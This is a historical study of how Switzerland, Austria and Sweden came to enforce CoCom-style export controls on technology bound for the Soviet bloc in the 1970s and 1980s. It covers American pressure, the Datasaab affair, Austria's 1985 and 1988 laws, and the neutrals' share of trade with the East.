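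The lawyers knew of only one case in which the Swiss had used the new rule. Customs had impounded a VAX computer in the Zurich transit zone on its way from Italy to the Soviet bloc, apparently because an officer noticed that the crates were badly labelled. The lawyers suspected that customs had found it by luck, because the shipment was clearly bound for a bloc country and a routine check of its papers should have caught it. They also reasoned that the Swiss would gladly have publicised a success if the system had worked as designed. This second argument is weak, because the same study describes how carefully Swiss officials avoided publicity about their export controls.

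Economics minister Delamuraz gave parliament a more favourable account in March 1987. According to *Interpellation Spalti* (1987), the record of that debate, he said the ban had largely achieved the deterrent effect the government wanted, but he gave no figures. The CIA's lawyers conceded that deterrence is nearly impossible to prove, because a diverter who avoids Zurich leaves no trace there. After fourteen months and one known seizure, neither side had much evidence.

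### What Swiss firms could still sell

Swiss-origin goods on the list could go to the Soviet bloc with a Swiss licence and no one else's consent, but the Swiss held the total to what they still called *courant normal*. In 1987 this came to 55 to 60 million francs a year, or about $37 to $40 million. The CIA put that at 2.7 percent of all Swiss exports to the bloc in 1986, and Swiss officials believed their industry could have sold considerably more.

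The limit was a target that officials revised from time to time to account for inflation, growth in total Swiss exports and in exports to the bloc, and changes to CoCom's list. If CoCom removed items from its list, fewer sales would count towards the target, and the Swiss indicated that they might lower the target. When demand exceeded the target, officials put exporters on a waiting list and served them in order of application.

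The Americans were troubled that the limit applied only to value, so a million francs' worth of the most advanced machine tools on the list counted the same as a million francs' worth of the least advanced. American officials proposed "prior consultations", at which their experts would warn the Swiss in advance about particularly sensitive sales. The Swiss refused, saying this would amount to joining CoCom. They said they already stopped some especially sensitive exports on their own judgement, but the CIA could not verify this because Swiss law forbade officials to reveal details of companies' business.

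Trade statistics suggest that the Americans had some reason to worry about the quality of Swiss exports to the Eastern bloc. In 1986 high technology made up 21.2 percent of those exports and 20.8 percent of Swiss exports to the world, according to *Österreich und das COCOM*, by the Austrian economist Stankövsky. For the OECD as a whole, the shares were 8.7 percent and 14.4 percent. Industrial countries in general thus sold the East a less advanced mix of goods than they sold elsewhere, while the Swiss sold it a mix about as advanced as their exports overall. But most of these Swiss high-technology exports cannot have been on the control list, because listed goods made up less than 3 percent of Swiss sales to the bloc. The figures also do not show how useful the goods were to the Soviet military.

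### The component rule

Many Swiss machines contained foreign parts, some of them imported under a Swiss Blue. The division treated such a machine as Swiss if the controlled foreign parts made up no more than 10 to 15 percent of its final value and were so well integrated that a buyer could not easily remove them without seriously damaging the machine.

Suppose a machine worth 1,000,000 francs contained controlled American parts worth 120,000 francs, or 12 percent of its value. This was below the upper limit of 15 percent, so if the parts were well integrated, the division could class the machine as Swiss. The maker could then sell it to a Soviet factory without asking Washington, as long as there was room under that year's target. An official who applied the lower limit of 10 percent would have refused, so when the parts were worth between 100,000 and 150,000 francs, the outcome depended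 largely on the division's discretion.

If a machine worth 1,000,000 francs contained 200,000 francs' worth of controlled parts, their share would be 20 percent. The machine would not meet either limit, and the maker would need the consent of the country that had supplied the parts. If the maker put the same parts into a larger machine worth 1,400,000 francs, their share would fall to about 14 percent and the sale could go ahead, even though the parts would be just as sensitive.

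The Swiss argued that Switzerland had "consumed" a part once it was built into a Swiss machine, so the importer had kept the promise made under the Swiss Blue. The Americans did not accept this. Under US rules, Stankövsky explains, a foreign product on the American control list remained subject to American control if its maker had used controlled American parts or technology. A sale could therefore violate American rules even if it was legal under Swiss law. The United States could not stop the machine at the Swiss border, but it could refuse the maker licences for further parts, which presumably made the larger Swiss exporters more careful than Swiss law required.

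### An agreement that had ended in 1954

The CIA's lawyers traced the limit on Swiss exports to the 1951 "gentlemen's agreement" (the Hotz-Linder agreement) and wrote as if it were still in force. They said that the United States had tolerated this trade for 35 years, and that this was one reason the Swiss resented pressure to give it up. Historians, however, date the agreement's formal end to September 1954.

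Both can be right, because the Swiss controls did not depend on the agreement. The resolution that introduced import certificates predated the agreement by almost six months and remained in force until a new ordinance replaced it in June 1983. The licence requirement for Swiss goods also outlasted the agreement, and the Americans continued to tolerate limited Swiss trade with the East.

By the 1980s, however, the Swiss were again applying *courant normal* to listed goods, rather than the narrower *courant essentiel* that Linder had obtained. The CIA's lawyers seem to have merged the two standards. Stankövsky also merges them, describing the agreement as a commitment to prevent diversion and keep Swiss exports to the East at the level of normal trade.

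Each government also had a reason to prefer its own version. American officials could hold the Swiss to an agreement. The Federal Council described the system to parliament as "autonomous" and attributed the limit to a Swiss tradition, rooted in neutrality policy, of not undercutting one military alliance's restrictions on another with unusually large deliveries. This explanation let it avoid mentioning a promise to the Americans.

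### Where the controls leaked

CoCom members themselves caused one of the worst gaps. The Swiss enforced another country's re-export controls only if that country asked for a Swiss Blue, and many members did not bother. The United States asked most consistently. West Germany usually asked for individual licences, but not for the bulk licences that covered much of its high-technology trade. France was lax, and Italy was worse, reportedly using its indifference to re-export controls as a selling point. If an Italian supplier sent a listed computer to Zurich without a certificate, the buyer could send it on with only a Swiss export licence, which the division granted routinely.

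Swiss officials had long complained about this. The Americans wanted them to issue certificates even when the supplier country had not asked for one, but the Swiss replied that this, too, would amount to joining CoCom. They could present certificates as a neutral service available to any country that requested them, but controls that nobody had requested would have been Switzerland's own embargo. The National Academies panel confirmed the substance of the Swiss complaint, finding that CoCom members differed widely in how they controlled sales to other Western countries, that few of them made end-use checks there, and that this was the weakest part of the whole system.

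Letterbox companies, which were Swiss only on paper, could buy controlled goods in one country and sell them in another without the goods ever entering Switzerland. Swiss law did not regulate such trade. When Spalti raised the issue in the 1987 debate, Delamuraz answered that the conditions for obtaining a Swiss Blue kept the risk low and that customs officers inspected transit papers and cargo. Both safeguards worked only if the goods reached Switzerland. Delamuraz also said that the federal prosecutor investigated suspicious firms, but the prosecutor could do little about deals that were legal under Swiss law.

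Punishments were rare and light. The 1982 law allowed fines of up to 100,000 francs, and up to a year in prison for serious deliberate violations. The American embassy knew of one firm prosecuted for re-exporting goods without permission, which had paid 5,000 francs. Customs could impose much heavier penalties, up to six times the value of the goods, but did not publish them, so there may have been cases the CIA never heard of.

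Spalti, who supported the controls and thought them reliable on the whole, shared some of the American lawyers' doubts about enforcement. He told parliament that pending cases concerned him, and asked whether customs had enough qualified staff to finish them before the time limit for prosecution ran out. Delamuraz assured him that investigations were effective and timely. The lawyers themselves conceded that they had no ready evidence against the Swiss belief that Switzerland's system worked at least as well as that of any CoCom country except the United States, but this was not a very high standard, given their criticism of enforcement in Italy and France.

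### Article 271

American officials could not carry out their own end-use checks in Swiss factories. Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code makes it a crime, punishable by imprisonment, to perform official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission. Factory owners risked prosecution as well, because Article 273 forbids anyone to disclose business secrets to a foreign government, and the Swiss applied these rules even to people who volunteered the information. Austria, by contrast, let American officials make their own checks if they gave notice.

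The Federal Council could waive the ban. It had done so once, to let American officials join an inspection of food and drug laboratories, but never for export controls. It also refused to let the United States post a customs attaché to Bern, partly because the attaché would have needed an exception for every investigation. Swiss officials also objected that an accredited attaché would make their informal cooperation with the Americans too formal.

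That cooperation made up for much of what Article 271 prevented. The Swiss carried out checks themselves when the Americans asked, before a licence was issued and after the goods were delivered, and sometimes told the embassy about suspicious goods without being asked. The Swiss attorney general ruled that companies could give their American suppliers the names of their customers, a list of the items sold, and either the price or the quantity. American suppliers could also review documents to see whether a Swiss customer had met the terms of a licence, but they could not search its files at will. American embassy staff generally thought that the Swiss checks reduced the problem. But Swiss officials decided what to inspect and what to report, so the Americans had to trust the results.

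The Americans could obtain evidence that would stand up in court through a legal assistance treaty in force since 1977. It required the suspected act to be a crime in both countries, and the CIA's lawyers were unsure whether the Swiss would help in export cases. The Swiss Supreme Court had gone some way towards settling this on 14 July 1986, when it ruled that Switzerland could not refuse a request merely because the alleged offence concerned American bans on exporting high technology (Kochinke 1987, *Swiss Double Criminality in Export Control Investigations*). However, the procedure was slow and more useful for convicting a diverter than for stopping a shipment.

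The lawyers advised American officials to use the existing private channels to ask the Swiss for proof that the controls worked, and not to press for stricter Swiss laws.

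## How Austria and Sweden were brought to tighten controls in the 1980s

American officials pressed Austria and Sweden for stricter laws. In 1980 neither country had much legislation that could stop a controlled computer from being shipped to the Soviet bloc. Both relied on informal arrangements, which had caused little trouble in the 1970s because the United States was relaxing the embargo.

Austria had issued import certificates since 1954, but they had no legal basis until 1985. Stankövsky describes the certificate as an informal note confirming that an importer had made a private promise to the trade minister. If the importer broke the promise by sending the goods to Prague, the ministry could tell the supplier country but could not punish anyone. Under a 1976 customs agreement, the Americans repeatedly asked for help with suspicious shipments. The Austrians sometimes had to refuse on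 formal grounds, because the customs service, which was Austria's party to the agreement, belonged to the finance ministry, while the trade ministry was responsible for controlling the goods.

Sweden had deliberately given up its controls in December 1967, when the government ended its unofficial commitment to the CoCom lists. With an election due the following year, it acted because it knew that a dissertation by Gunnar Adler-Karlsson would soon expose the commitment. The Americans then examined Swedish licence applications more thoroughly, which caused delays (Stenlås and Nilsson, in Eloranta and Ojala). Swedish companies could avoid these delays by giving a letter of assurance, in which they promised to follow American re-export rules and to account for American goods on demand. American authorities could then audit them in Sweden. Ending the commitment had brought the government's practice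 back into line with its neutrality policy, but it also led to a foreign state supervising Swedish firms directly.

American policy hardened after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. A 1976 Pentagon report, from a group under Fred Bucy, a vice president of the electronics company Texas Instruments, had already called for much stricter controls on information technology, know-how and dual-use goods. The Reagan administration took up its recommendations from 1981. By then, businesses in Austria and Sweden routinely used American computers and chips. In a 1984 survey by the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce, 64 percent of companies said they could not survive without American technology. Washington could therefore withhold more than in the 1950s, but it also had to track many more goods, since any importer of computers could become a source for diverters.

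### The chip plant at Unterpremstätten

VOEST-Alpine, Austria's state-owned steel group, was in growing financial trouble from the late 1970s. Nationalised companies in Austria did not lay off workers at the time, so the group looked for other things to make as demand for steel shrank. In the early 1980s it agreed to set up a joint venture with American Microsystems Inc., a chip maker that the Gould group later took over. American Microsystems held 51 percent and VOEST-Alpine 49 percent. The venture, Austria Mikrosysteme International, is better known as Austria Mikro Systeme. Its plant at Unterpremstätten, near Graz, made chips designed for particular customers and uses.

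The plant needed American equipment, which could not leave the United States without a licence. *Hidden Hands and Cross-Purposes* quotes the political scientist Paul Luif as noting that the US administration delayed the export of the fabrication equipment. According to Stankövsky, it also tied the licences for the technology to strict conditions. He suspects that the project may have first drawn American attention to Austria, and calls it possibly decisive for the Austrian decision to tighten controls. Rathkolb also considers it an important trigger.

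The plant was producing chips when Stankövsky wrote in 1990, so the Americans must eventually have let it have the equipment it needed. He does not give the date or conditions of the release, so it is uncertain whether the equipment arrived before or after Austria changed its law. Austria had begun to give way well before then. The historian Mueller finds in *A Good Example of Peaceful Coexistence?* (2011) that American accusations eased after Chancellor Bruno Kreisky visited the United States in 1983 and Austria made significant concessions. That year the US government reached understandings on re-exports with Austria, Finland and Sweden. Switzerland refused to adhere to them formally but still restricted its exports.

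The chip plant was part of a wider campaign. In the autumn of 1982 two senior Pentagon officials, Fred Iklé and Richard Perle, held a press conference that led to headlines about Austria as a gateway for strategic technology. It surprised Austrian diplomats, and the State Department apparently had no part in it. Rathkolb writes that the US Department of Commerce then issued rules prohibiting export licences for Austria. Stankövsky describes only a threat, which fits better with the fact that trade continued. Austria risked being removed from the list of countries that American manufacturers could supply under bulk licences, which let them ship to approved customers without applying separately for each sale. Individual licences took a very long time. Losing bulk licences would have hurt every Austrian firm that depended on American technology, so the government probably worried about this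 more than about the delay to the fabrication equipment, which hurt one company.

It is hard to say how much technology was leaking through Austria. The Department of Commerce maintained that 15 percent of the people and firms it had denied licences for trade with the East were headquartered in Austria. But according to American studies cited by Mueller, Austria accounted for only 1.8 percent of Western high-technology exports to the Eastern bloc in 1981, compared with 28.9 percent for West Germany and 3.3 percent for the United States. These studies are weak evidence against the American charge, because smugglers do not report their sales and the charge was about goods passing through Austria rather than Austrian products. Stankövsky was certain that some Austrian traders had evaded the embargo.

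In July 1984 the *Wall Street Journal* quoted an unnamed American investigator as saying he did not like the Russians but hated the Austrians. The Austrian government demanded an apology, and an assistant secretary of state, Richard McCormack, telephoned the ambassador, Thomas Klestil, to apologize. McCormack also spoke of "extraordinary progress" in dealing with Austria on the problem. Experts at the National Security Council were pleased with the signals from Vienna that year. Rathkolb finds that American officials held back noticeably while the Austrians worked on their legislation, because they did not want to appear to be dictating it.

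### The law of January 1985

Austrian politicians had long rejected the accusations and refused to change the country's controls. The government set up a working group of officials from several ministries, which first waited to see how Switzerland would react. In the second half of 1984 the group drafted an amendment to the Foreign Trade Act. Parliament received the bill on 27 November and it became law on 12 December, according to the American Society of International Law's *Austria: Foreign Trade Act Amendments* (1986). The official gazette published it on 8 January 1985, and it took effect the next day.

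The amendment required a licence to export computers and their parts, a considerable change in a country that had restricted hardly any exports except farm products. It also turned the import certificate into a formal administrative decision to which the trade ministry could attach conditions. A Viennese dealer who imported an American computer under a certificate could now export it only with the ministry's consent, even after modifying it. If the dealer sold it to a firm in Linz, that firm had to accept the same condition in writing, and the ministry had to be able to inspect records of the sale at any time. If someone then sent the computer to Budapest without permission, officials had to report the offence to prosecutors. The penalties were fines and up to two years in prison.

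The law did not mention the Soviet bloc. As Stankövsky points out, Austria could have used the same provisions to stop Soviet goods from going to the West. Chancellor Fred Sinowatz had publicly rejected NATO demands for a ban on exporting technology made in Austria, and the government refused to formally adopt the CoCom lists.

Without a list, however, officials had no good way to deal with Austrian products that contained controlled imports, such as a machine with an American chip. For a long time the authorities held that the ordinary customs rules on origin should decide whether such a product was Austrian. Under Austria's free-trade agreements, it usually was if enough of its value, in most cases 50 percent, had been added in the country. Switzerland was much stricter, limiting foreign parts to 10 to 15 percent, and the Americans recognised neither rule. The Austrians also tried to distinguish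 parts that worked only as components of the finished product from parts that a buyer could remove and use separately, but this did not work well either.

That left Austria two ways to enforce the promises in its import certificates. It could ban the export of everything that had come into contact with controlled goods, or its officials could check each finished machine against the CoCom lists. The ban would have been stricter than the rules in CoCom countries and, because the law treated all destinations alike, would have blocked sales to West Germany as well. In practice, officials used the lists, which their government had refused to adopt.

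Stankövsky doubts that the 1985 system was a success. The paperwork for passing promises from buyer to buyer was burdensome, and the rules may have been tougher on Austrian companies than CoCom rules were on their competitors. The Americans were not satisfied either, mainly because of goods in transit.

### Transit and the law of 1988

Before 1988 Austrian officials had no legal right to seize goods in transit or in the country's customs-free zones, even when the Americans had identified a particular shipment. A trader could declare that a computer was travelling from West Germany to Italy and redirect it to the East from Austria. The US National Academies' *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports*, from visits in early 1986, record Austrian customs officials saying that they could act if a shipment was mislabelled, but did not have the staff to look for "needles in the haystack" without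 a tip.

In April 1987 President Reagan told Klestil that the huge volume of transit shipments made Austria a target for diverters, and that a transit control regime would show that Austria was serious about protecting American technology. The background notes for the meeting, which Rathkolb found, credit the Austrians with going beyond their own law in 1985, when they "bent the rules" to help stop diversions. But in 1986 the same approach failed to catch much of a large quantity of computer equipment on its way to Eastern Europe. Informal help was therefore no longer enough, and the Americans wanted a law. Reagan raised the matter again, in less detail, when Chancellor Franz Vranitzky visited him on 21 May.

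Austria and the United States reached an understanding in July 1987, shortly before a CoCom meeting. The Austrian agencies agreed to change the law and introduce comprehensive controls on transit. An unsigned twelve-page memorandum of conversation set out the details. Austria thus avoided a formal agreement with the United States, as Switzerland had in 1951. This time, however, the results soon became public, when the gazette published a new amendment to the Foreign Trade Act on 3 November 1987. The amendment took effect at the beginning of 1988.

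The amendment required an export licence for every product on List C, an annex that corresponded to the CoCom list. The import certificate became less important because officials could check the finished product against the list when it left the country, instead of tracing what had happened to each imported part. The new rules also covered goods in transit for the first time. After CoCom revised its list, Austria updated List C in July 1988.

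Customs officers could not always tell whether a product needed a licence, because the list defined computers by technical performance rather than by tariff category. The law solved this by making exporters responsible. Customs relied on their declarations, and business owners were also liable for their employees' mistakes.

Austrian law required a licence for exports of listed products to any country. But from March 1988 customs offices automatically approved transit trade with members of the European Community and the European Free Trade Association. In April 1989 they extended automatic approval to exports to those countries worth up to 60,000 schillings, and in October to all listed exports to them except supercomputers. By then, personal computers could go anywhere with automatic approval. Each of these steps made the law's application more favourable to the West, although its text still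 treated East and West equally.

The treatment of Austrian-made goods remained unsettled. A company that developed an advanced product without controlled foreign parts still needed a licence if the product was on the list. But Austrian politicians had repeatedly declared that exports of Austrian products to the East were unrestricted, so the ministry would presumably have had to grant one. If the East could buy a comparable product outside the United States, American officials would first negotiate with the foreign supplier and might then remove the product from their own control list. Stankövsky did not know whether they had ever held such negotiations with Austria. He mentions press reports of an American complaint about Austrian forging machines that the Soviet Union had allegedly used to make mortars. Rathkolb knows of only one case in which Austrian-made technology became a problem for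 the CoCom experts.

Austria and the United States also worked together more closely on enforcement. Kochinke (1987), in *Austrian-U.S. Cooperation in Export Control Enforcement Enhanced*, notes that investigators had targeted Austrian companies several times because they assumed Austria was a suitable corridor for diversion. American officials could make their own end-use checks in Austria if they gave notice, which Article 271 ruled out in Switzerland. The concession may have had practical benefits for Austria, whose customs service was short of staff, but it let a foreign government inspect goods on the territory of a neutral state. Swedish companies that signed letters of assurance had accepted a similar arrangement.

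### The American veto on the Viggen

In Sweden, the Americans could put pressure on the armed forces as well as on industry. Stenlås and Nilsson note that the Viggen, a fighter-bomber that symbolised the country's independent position in the Cold War, depended on American technology. Sweden built the aircraft's engine under licence from the American company Pratt & Whitney, as a minister told the upper house of India's parliament (Rajya Sabha, *Calling Attention to a Matter of Urgent Public Importance*, 1978).

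India was then looking for a new strike aircraft, and the Viggen was one of three candidates. American cables published by The Hindu mention negotiations over 50 aircraft at $4–5 million each, or $200–250 million in total. A cable of 6 August 1976 reported that the US government would not accept the transfer to India of any version with classified American components. Washington would also oppose letting India build the aircraft, because of the American technology in its engine, electronics and even aerodynamic design.

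In May 1978 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told President Carter that he had decided to refuse the Swedish request. In August he explained, in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (1978), that Washington was trying to restrain arms sales to the subcontinent and would not itself have sold equivalent aircraft to India or Pakistan. The refusal had little to do with the Soviet Union. Sweden had accepted American re-export control in 1952 to get access to military technology, and by 1978 that control gave the United States a say in Swedish exports to a country outside the Soviet bloc.

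The United States also wanted to stop Britain from selling India the Jaguar, another of the candidates, but it could only try to persuade the British. British officials replied that they had been politically committed to the sale since August 1975, and in October 1978 the press reported that India would buy 40 Jaguars. Vance (1979), in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, wrote that the Americans had encouraged the British not to sell, whereas they had refused Sweden permission to sell the Viggen because it contained American components. The veto may not have deprived Sweden of the order, since Robert Blackwill, an official who commented on the case at the White House, thought that the Viggen would not win the competition anyway.

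Vance knew that the refusal had damaged relations, and gave this as one reason for offering Sweden American jet-engine technology for a planned attack aircraft, with part of the production in Sweden. Carter had approved the offer by September 1978, on the condition that the engines were for the Swedish armed forces and not for export. Vance conceded in his memorandum that the aircraft would probably be uneconomical without foreign sales. The offer would therefore have given the United States a veto over exports of this aircraft as well.

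### The Datasaab affair

The dispute that changed Swedish policy began with a civilian order. In 1975 Stansaab, a partly state-owned company later called Datasaab, beat a French and an American competitor to a contract for a computerised air traffic control system in the Soviet Union. The system contained American components, so the Soviet side worried that the company would not be able to deliver it. Sweden's minister of industry, Rune Johansson, assured the Soviet trade minister that Sweden would press the Americans hard for the necessary permission.

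The American authorities refused the licence in 1977, when deliveries were already under way. They feared that the Soviet military would use the system to track friendly and enemy aircraft, as the Swedish air force did with Stril 60, which used the same technology. After negotiations they accepted a reduced version, provided that the Swedish government asked permission for each delivery. But this version still would not work without 24 circuits that the Americans had refused to license. According to Stenlås and Nilsson, Swedish technicians took the circuits to Moscow, ostensibly for testing, and left them there.

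Swedish media reported the violation in November 1980. The Swedish government denied it, but a CIA investigation later found that restricted components had gone to the Soviet Union. In February 1981 an internal Pentagon document described Sweden as no longer reliable in military matters and advised caution in sharing technology with it. That summer the United States refused to sell Sweden Sidewinder missiles. It also withheld permission to use the General Electric 404 engine in the Gripen, the planned successor to the Viggen fighter, endangering the whole project. Ericsson, which had taken over Datasaab, had to pay the largest fine yet imposed for breaking export-control rules.

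The American and Swedish governments reached entirely different estimates of the damage. American officials told Sven Hirdman, the Swedish state secretary for defence, that it ran to hundreds of millions of dollars and that the Soviets had gained four years of weapons development. They argued that American bombers and cruise missiles would find it hard to get through if the Soviets adopted the Swedish system for their air defences. Both governments had an interest in their figures, and the Reagan administration had another reason to treat the affair as serious, because it was then trying to regain control over technology passing through neutral states. Stenlås and Nilsson think it used the affair to make an example of Sweden.

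The Swedes tried to keep civilian and military technology apart, pointing out that they had handled secret American military equipment safely for decades. The Americans refused to release more of this equipment until Sweden accepted special controls on dual-use goods. In October 1981 Caspar Weinberger became the first American secretary of defence to visit Sweden. He told journalists that he did not regard the country as neutral, a remark his staff hastily corrected.

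### From the Arrangement to a Swedish law

Shortly after Weinberger's visit, the two governments agreed on a system they called "the Arrangement". The Americans had wanted Sweden to return formally to the CoCom rules. Sweden refused, but agreed that a Swedish authority would check the security of companies that wanted controlled American technology. The police declined the job because they would not act on behalf of the United States, so it went to the Defence Materiel Administration, which buys equipment for the Swedish armed forces. Its staff visited each company, told it what to improve and got it to promise to follow their instructions. They then issued the certificate that the US Department of Commerce required for an export licence. According to the National Academies, they repeated the visit every year for sensitive American computers.

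The Americans took this to mean that the Swedish government had accepted responsibility for the goods. The Swedes maintained that they had signed no binding agreement and so had not compromised their non-alignment. As in 1951, each government could describe the same practice in the way that suited it.

The Arrangement relied on companies to cooperate and did little about those set up to break the rules. Foreign and Swedish "techno-bandits" founded companies in Sweden solely to re-export controlled goods to the Warsaw Pact. Customs officers could hardly act against them, because Sweden had no export-control law and it was unclear which products they should stop. In 1983 a diversion through Sweden attracted a great deal of attention. The best-known diversions involved the VAX 11/780, a powerful American computer. The National Academies found that the publicity had done much to change Swedish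 attitudes.

After the 1983 case the Pentagon put Sweden on its list of risky non-communist countries. Sweden accepted an export-control attaché at the American embassy, which Switzerland refused to do, and added a council of scientific advisers to its arms-export inspectorate. Swedish companies also pressed their government to regulate exports, because they were having difficulty with the American authorities and risked coming under American jurisdiction as long as Sweden had no rules of its own. In 1986 Sweden adopted an export-control law, with an ordinance dated 27 February, and the Pentagon took Sweden off the list. Sweden then made smaller changes until 1990 to bring its rules closer to CoCom's.

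### Section 5(k)

The United States also offered easier licensing to countries that tightened their controls. The Export Administration Act, the basis of American controls on dual-use goods, required the government to seek agreements with countries outside CoCom. Under section 5(k), a country that introduced controls equivalent to CoCom's was to receive the same treatment as a member. According to the National Academies, this meant in the mid-1980s that American firms could send less sensitive goods there under a general licence, without applying each time, and that other applications were approved automatically after 15 or 30 days unless officials objected. This could save months for an Austrian or Swedish manufacturer waiting for American parts, since European companies told the academies' delegation that six-month delays were frequent.

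In return, the Americans wanted countries outside CoCom to stop the re-export of CoCom goods without permission, monitor how Soviet-bloc buyers used goods re-exported with permission, control equivalent products of their own, and help with enforcement. When the academies' panel reported, no agreement had come close to meeting all four conditions. The European neutrals had agreed to control selected goods from CoCom countries but mostly not their own products.

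It is not entirely clear which countries received the full benefit. Rathkolb, citing a September 1987 newspaper report, writes that Switzerland and Sweden already enjoyed "preferential treatment" by then. But when the United States abolished individual licences for most controlled exports to CoCom countries in July 1989, it extended the exemption only to Switzerland and Finland. Stankövsky reports that neither Austria nor Sweden had received it by early 1990. Both accounts may be right if Sweden had faster licensing but not the later exemption. Austria was in that position after its 1988 law, with an accelerated procedure known as the 15/15 rule but without 5(k) status, although it expected to obtain the exemption in time.

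The Americans included Finland even though the Soviet Union accounted for a larger share of its foreign trade than of any other Western market economy's, so they were not simply rewarding distance from Moscow. Finland's trade with the Soviet Union still ran through a bilateral clearing agreement, which the Finnish authorities said let them monitor every export there.

Competition among the neutrals added to the reward's effect. If Switzerland had easy access to American chips and Austria did not, Austrian manufacturers would lose orders to Swiss ones. Stankövsky thinks that this risk influenced the Austrian government, and that the government found the CoCom list easier to adopt because other neutrals were already applying it in practice. The neutrals consulted each other and introduced their rules at around the same time. The Austrian law took effect in January 1985, the Swiss transit ordinance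 dates from December 1985 and the Swedish ordinance from February 1986. But they did not bargain as a group, so none of them could be sure that the others would hold out.

### How autonomous the controls were

Austrian officials told the National Academies in 1986 that their new export-control policy was "autonomous". They did not share the American view that controls were necessary, but they respected the United States' right to decide what its security required. Austria therefore applied whatever restrictions the country of origin had imposed. It could not accept the CoCom lists in full because of its neutrality, which depended on a stable economy and on trade. Exports made up 35 percent of its national product. Swedish officials and companies said they disliked American re-export control but would keep complying with it. The Swedish government took care not to appear to be working for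 the United States, but the Soviet Union still criticised it for doing so.

The change in American policy by 1985 explains the tighter controls better than neutrality, which had not changed. A neutral could reasonably want such controls even without outside pressure. Stankövsky writes that openly enforcing an embargo would contradict neutrality, but so would letting one side use the country to get around it. On this view, a neutral that stops diversion is keeping out of the conflict. But this argument applied equally in the 1970s, when Austria could not punish an importer for breaking a promise and Sweden had no state controls on dual-use exports at all.

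The order of events also counts against the claim that Austria and Sweden acted autonomously. Sweden accepted the Arrangement after the Americans had withheld missiles and an aircraft engine, and passed its law after they had put Sweden on the Pentagon's list. Austria legislated after the trouble over the chip plant and the threat to its bulk licences. Austria's 1985 law shows some independence, since the government kept the CoCom list out of it and the Americans had to ask for further controls. The evidence of American influence is much clearer for the 1988 law, because Austrian and American officials had agreed on its main points in detail four months before the gazette published it.

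The other part of the neutrals' defence, that they were protecting their access to technology, is much stronger. Stankövsky considers dependence on American imports a decisive reason for Austria's policy. He adds that the Eastern countries lost nothing by it, because if Austria had refused to cooperate, the United States would have cut off the technology and left none to re-export. This is convincing for American goods, but it does not explain why Austrian products should need a licence. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim to have acted autonomously, since a government that acts to keep its supplies is responding to whoever controls them. A Swedish government report from the 1980s was more candid, comparing the country's chances of influencing American export law with its chances of influencing the weather.

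## What the neutrals kept by staying outside

By the late 1980s the neutrals were enforcing much of an embargo they had refused to join. Their refusal still seems to have helped their trade with the East. During the Korean War neutral countries supplied roughly half of non-communist countries' exports to socialist Europe, and at the end of the 1950s their share was still close to 40 percent. Jensen-Eriksen, who takes these estimates from the historian Andrea Komlosy, concludes that the neutrals protected their interests in eastern markets better than CoCom members did.

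### A large share of a small trade

A share like this can rise while the trade itself collapses. If CoCom members sold the East $80 million of goods and the neutrals sold $20 million, and an embargo then cut each group's sales to $15 million, the neutrals' share would rise from 20 to 50 percent even though they had lost a quarter of their sales. Jensen-Eriksen accepts that the real figures largely reflect the general decline in East-West trade. Little of that trade was left, with the Soviet bloc accounting for about 2.3 percent of the non-communist world's trade in 1954 and 2.6 percent in 1955, according to the US government's *Survey of East-West Trade in 1955*.

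Switzerland belonged to a group with half the eastern market, but Eastern Europe's share of its own foreign trade fell from 8.5 percent in 1947 to 4 percent in 1952, according to Klaus Ammann's chapter in Eloranta and Ojala. Ammann also finds that this share declined much as it did in other Western European countries, and was about the same as in France or the Netherlands, both CoCom members.

Jensen-Eriksen gives two reasons for the neutrals' high share. Their export restrictions were looser than those of CoCom members, and communist governments seem to have regarded small neutral countries as less dangerous trading partners. But much of the trade had other origins. Finland had to deliver large war reparations to the Soviet Union between 1944 and 1952, and these deliveries led to extensive commercial trade. Austria had old ties to other parts of the former Habsburg Empire. Some of its factories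 were under Soviet management until 1955 and kept supplying the Soviet Union afterwards, and companies owned by the Austrian Communist Party once had a monopoly in parts of the eastern trade, as Stankövsky notes. Ireland, also neutral, sold the socialist countries very little.

The timing of Austria's trade with Czechoslovakia also counts against neutrality as the main cause. The historian Eduard Kubů finds that this trade held up much better than Czechoslovakia's trade with other developed capitalist countries, and that imports from Austria did not begin to fall until 1952. He attributes the later decline mainly to decisions in Prague, which cut coal deliveries by 40 percent between 1948 and 1954 and bought less Austrian refined steel because Czechoslovakia had begun to make its own. Austria was still occupied in these years and not yet neutral.

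By 1986 Finland, Austria, Switzerland and Sweden together supplied about 21 percent of OECD exports to the East. The figures for the 1950s use a different base, so the comparison is only rough, but the neutrals' advantage had clearly shrunk. Stankövsky also gives comparable figures for two CoCom members.

| 1986, percent | Share of OECD exports to the East, all goods | Share of OECD high-technology exports to the East | High technology in the country's own exports to the East |
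|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 10.0 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Austria | 6.0 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Switzerland | 3.1 | 7.7 | 21.2 |
| Sweden | 2.3 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| West Germany (without trade with East Germany) | 25.2 | 33.1 | 11.5 |
| France | 7.7 | 10.6 | 12.1 |

Switzerland was the only country outside CoCom that sold the East a larger proportion of high technology than members did, although Stankövsky points out that one would expect this of all non-members. West Germany, a CoCom member, supplied a third of all the high technology that OECD countries sold to the East. The category is wider than the embargo list, so most of these sales were probably legal under CoCom's rules. Still, a country did not need to be neutral to do well selling advanced goods to the East, and Austria and Sweden did rather badly. Austria made little high technology to begin with. Stankövsky nevertheless finds that taking part in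 the embargo did not hurt Austria's eastern exports, and its share of all OECD exports to the East rose from 4.9 percent in 1980 to 6 percent in 1986.

### Swiss machines and Swiss claims

Switzerland as a whole had little at stake. It did 94 percent of its trade with the capitalist West, according to Enderle-Burcel, Franaszek and colleagues in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on neutral countries' trade with the planned economies. The 1951 agreement with the Americans did little damage to the remaining 6 percent, except to machine exports.

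Ammann doubts that CoCom was to blame even for the machine makers' losses. He attributes low machine exports to the difficulty of dealing with planned economies and to Swiss companies' growing reluctance to accept eastern terms when they could get better ones elsewhere. When Swiss and Soviet delegations met in 1957, the Soviets complained that Swiss companies turned down orders or offered unacceptable delivery times and payment conditions. The Swiss complained that the Soviets wanted almost nothing but machines. Ammann's explanation fits the unused export quotas of the early 1950s, but it does not rule out American influence, since a manufacturer who feared the American blacklist could also have turned down an order by quoting an impossible delivery date.

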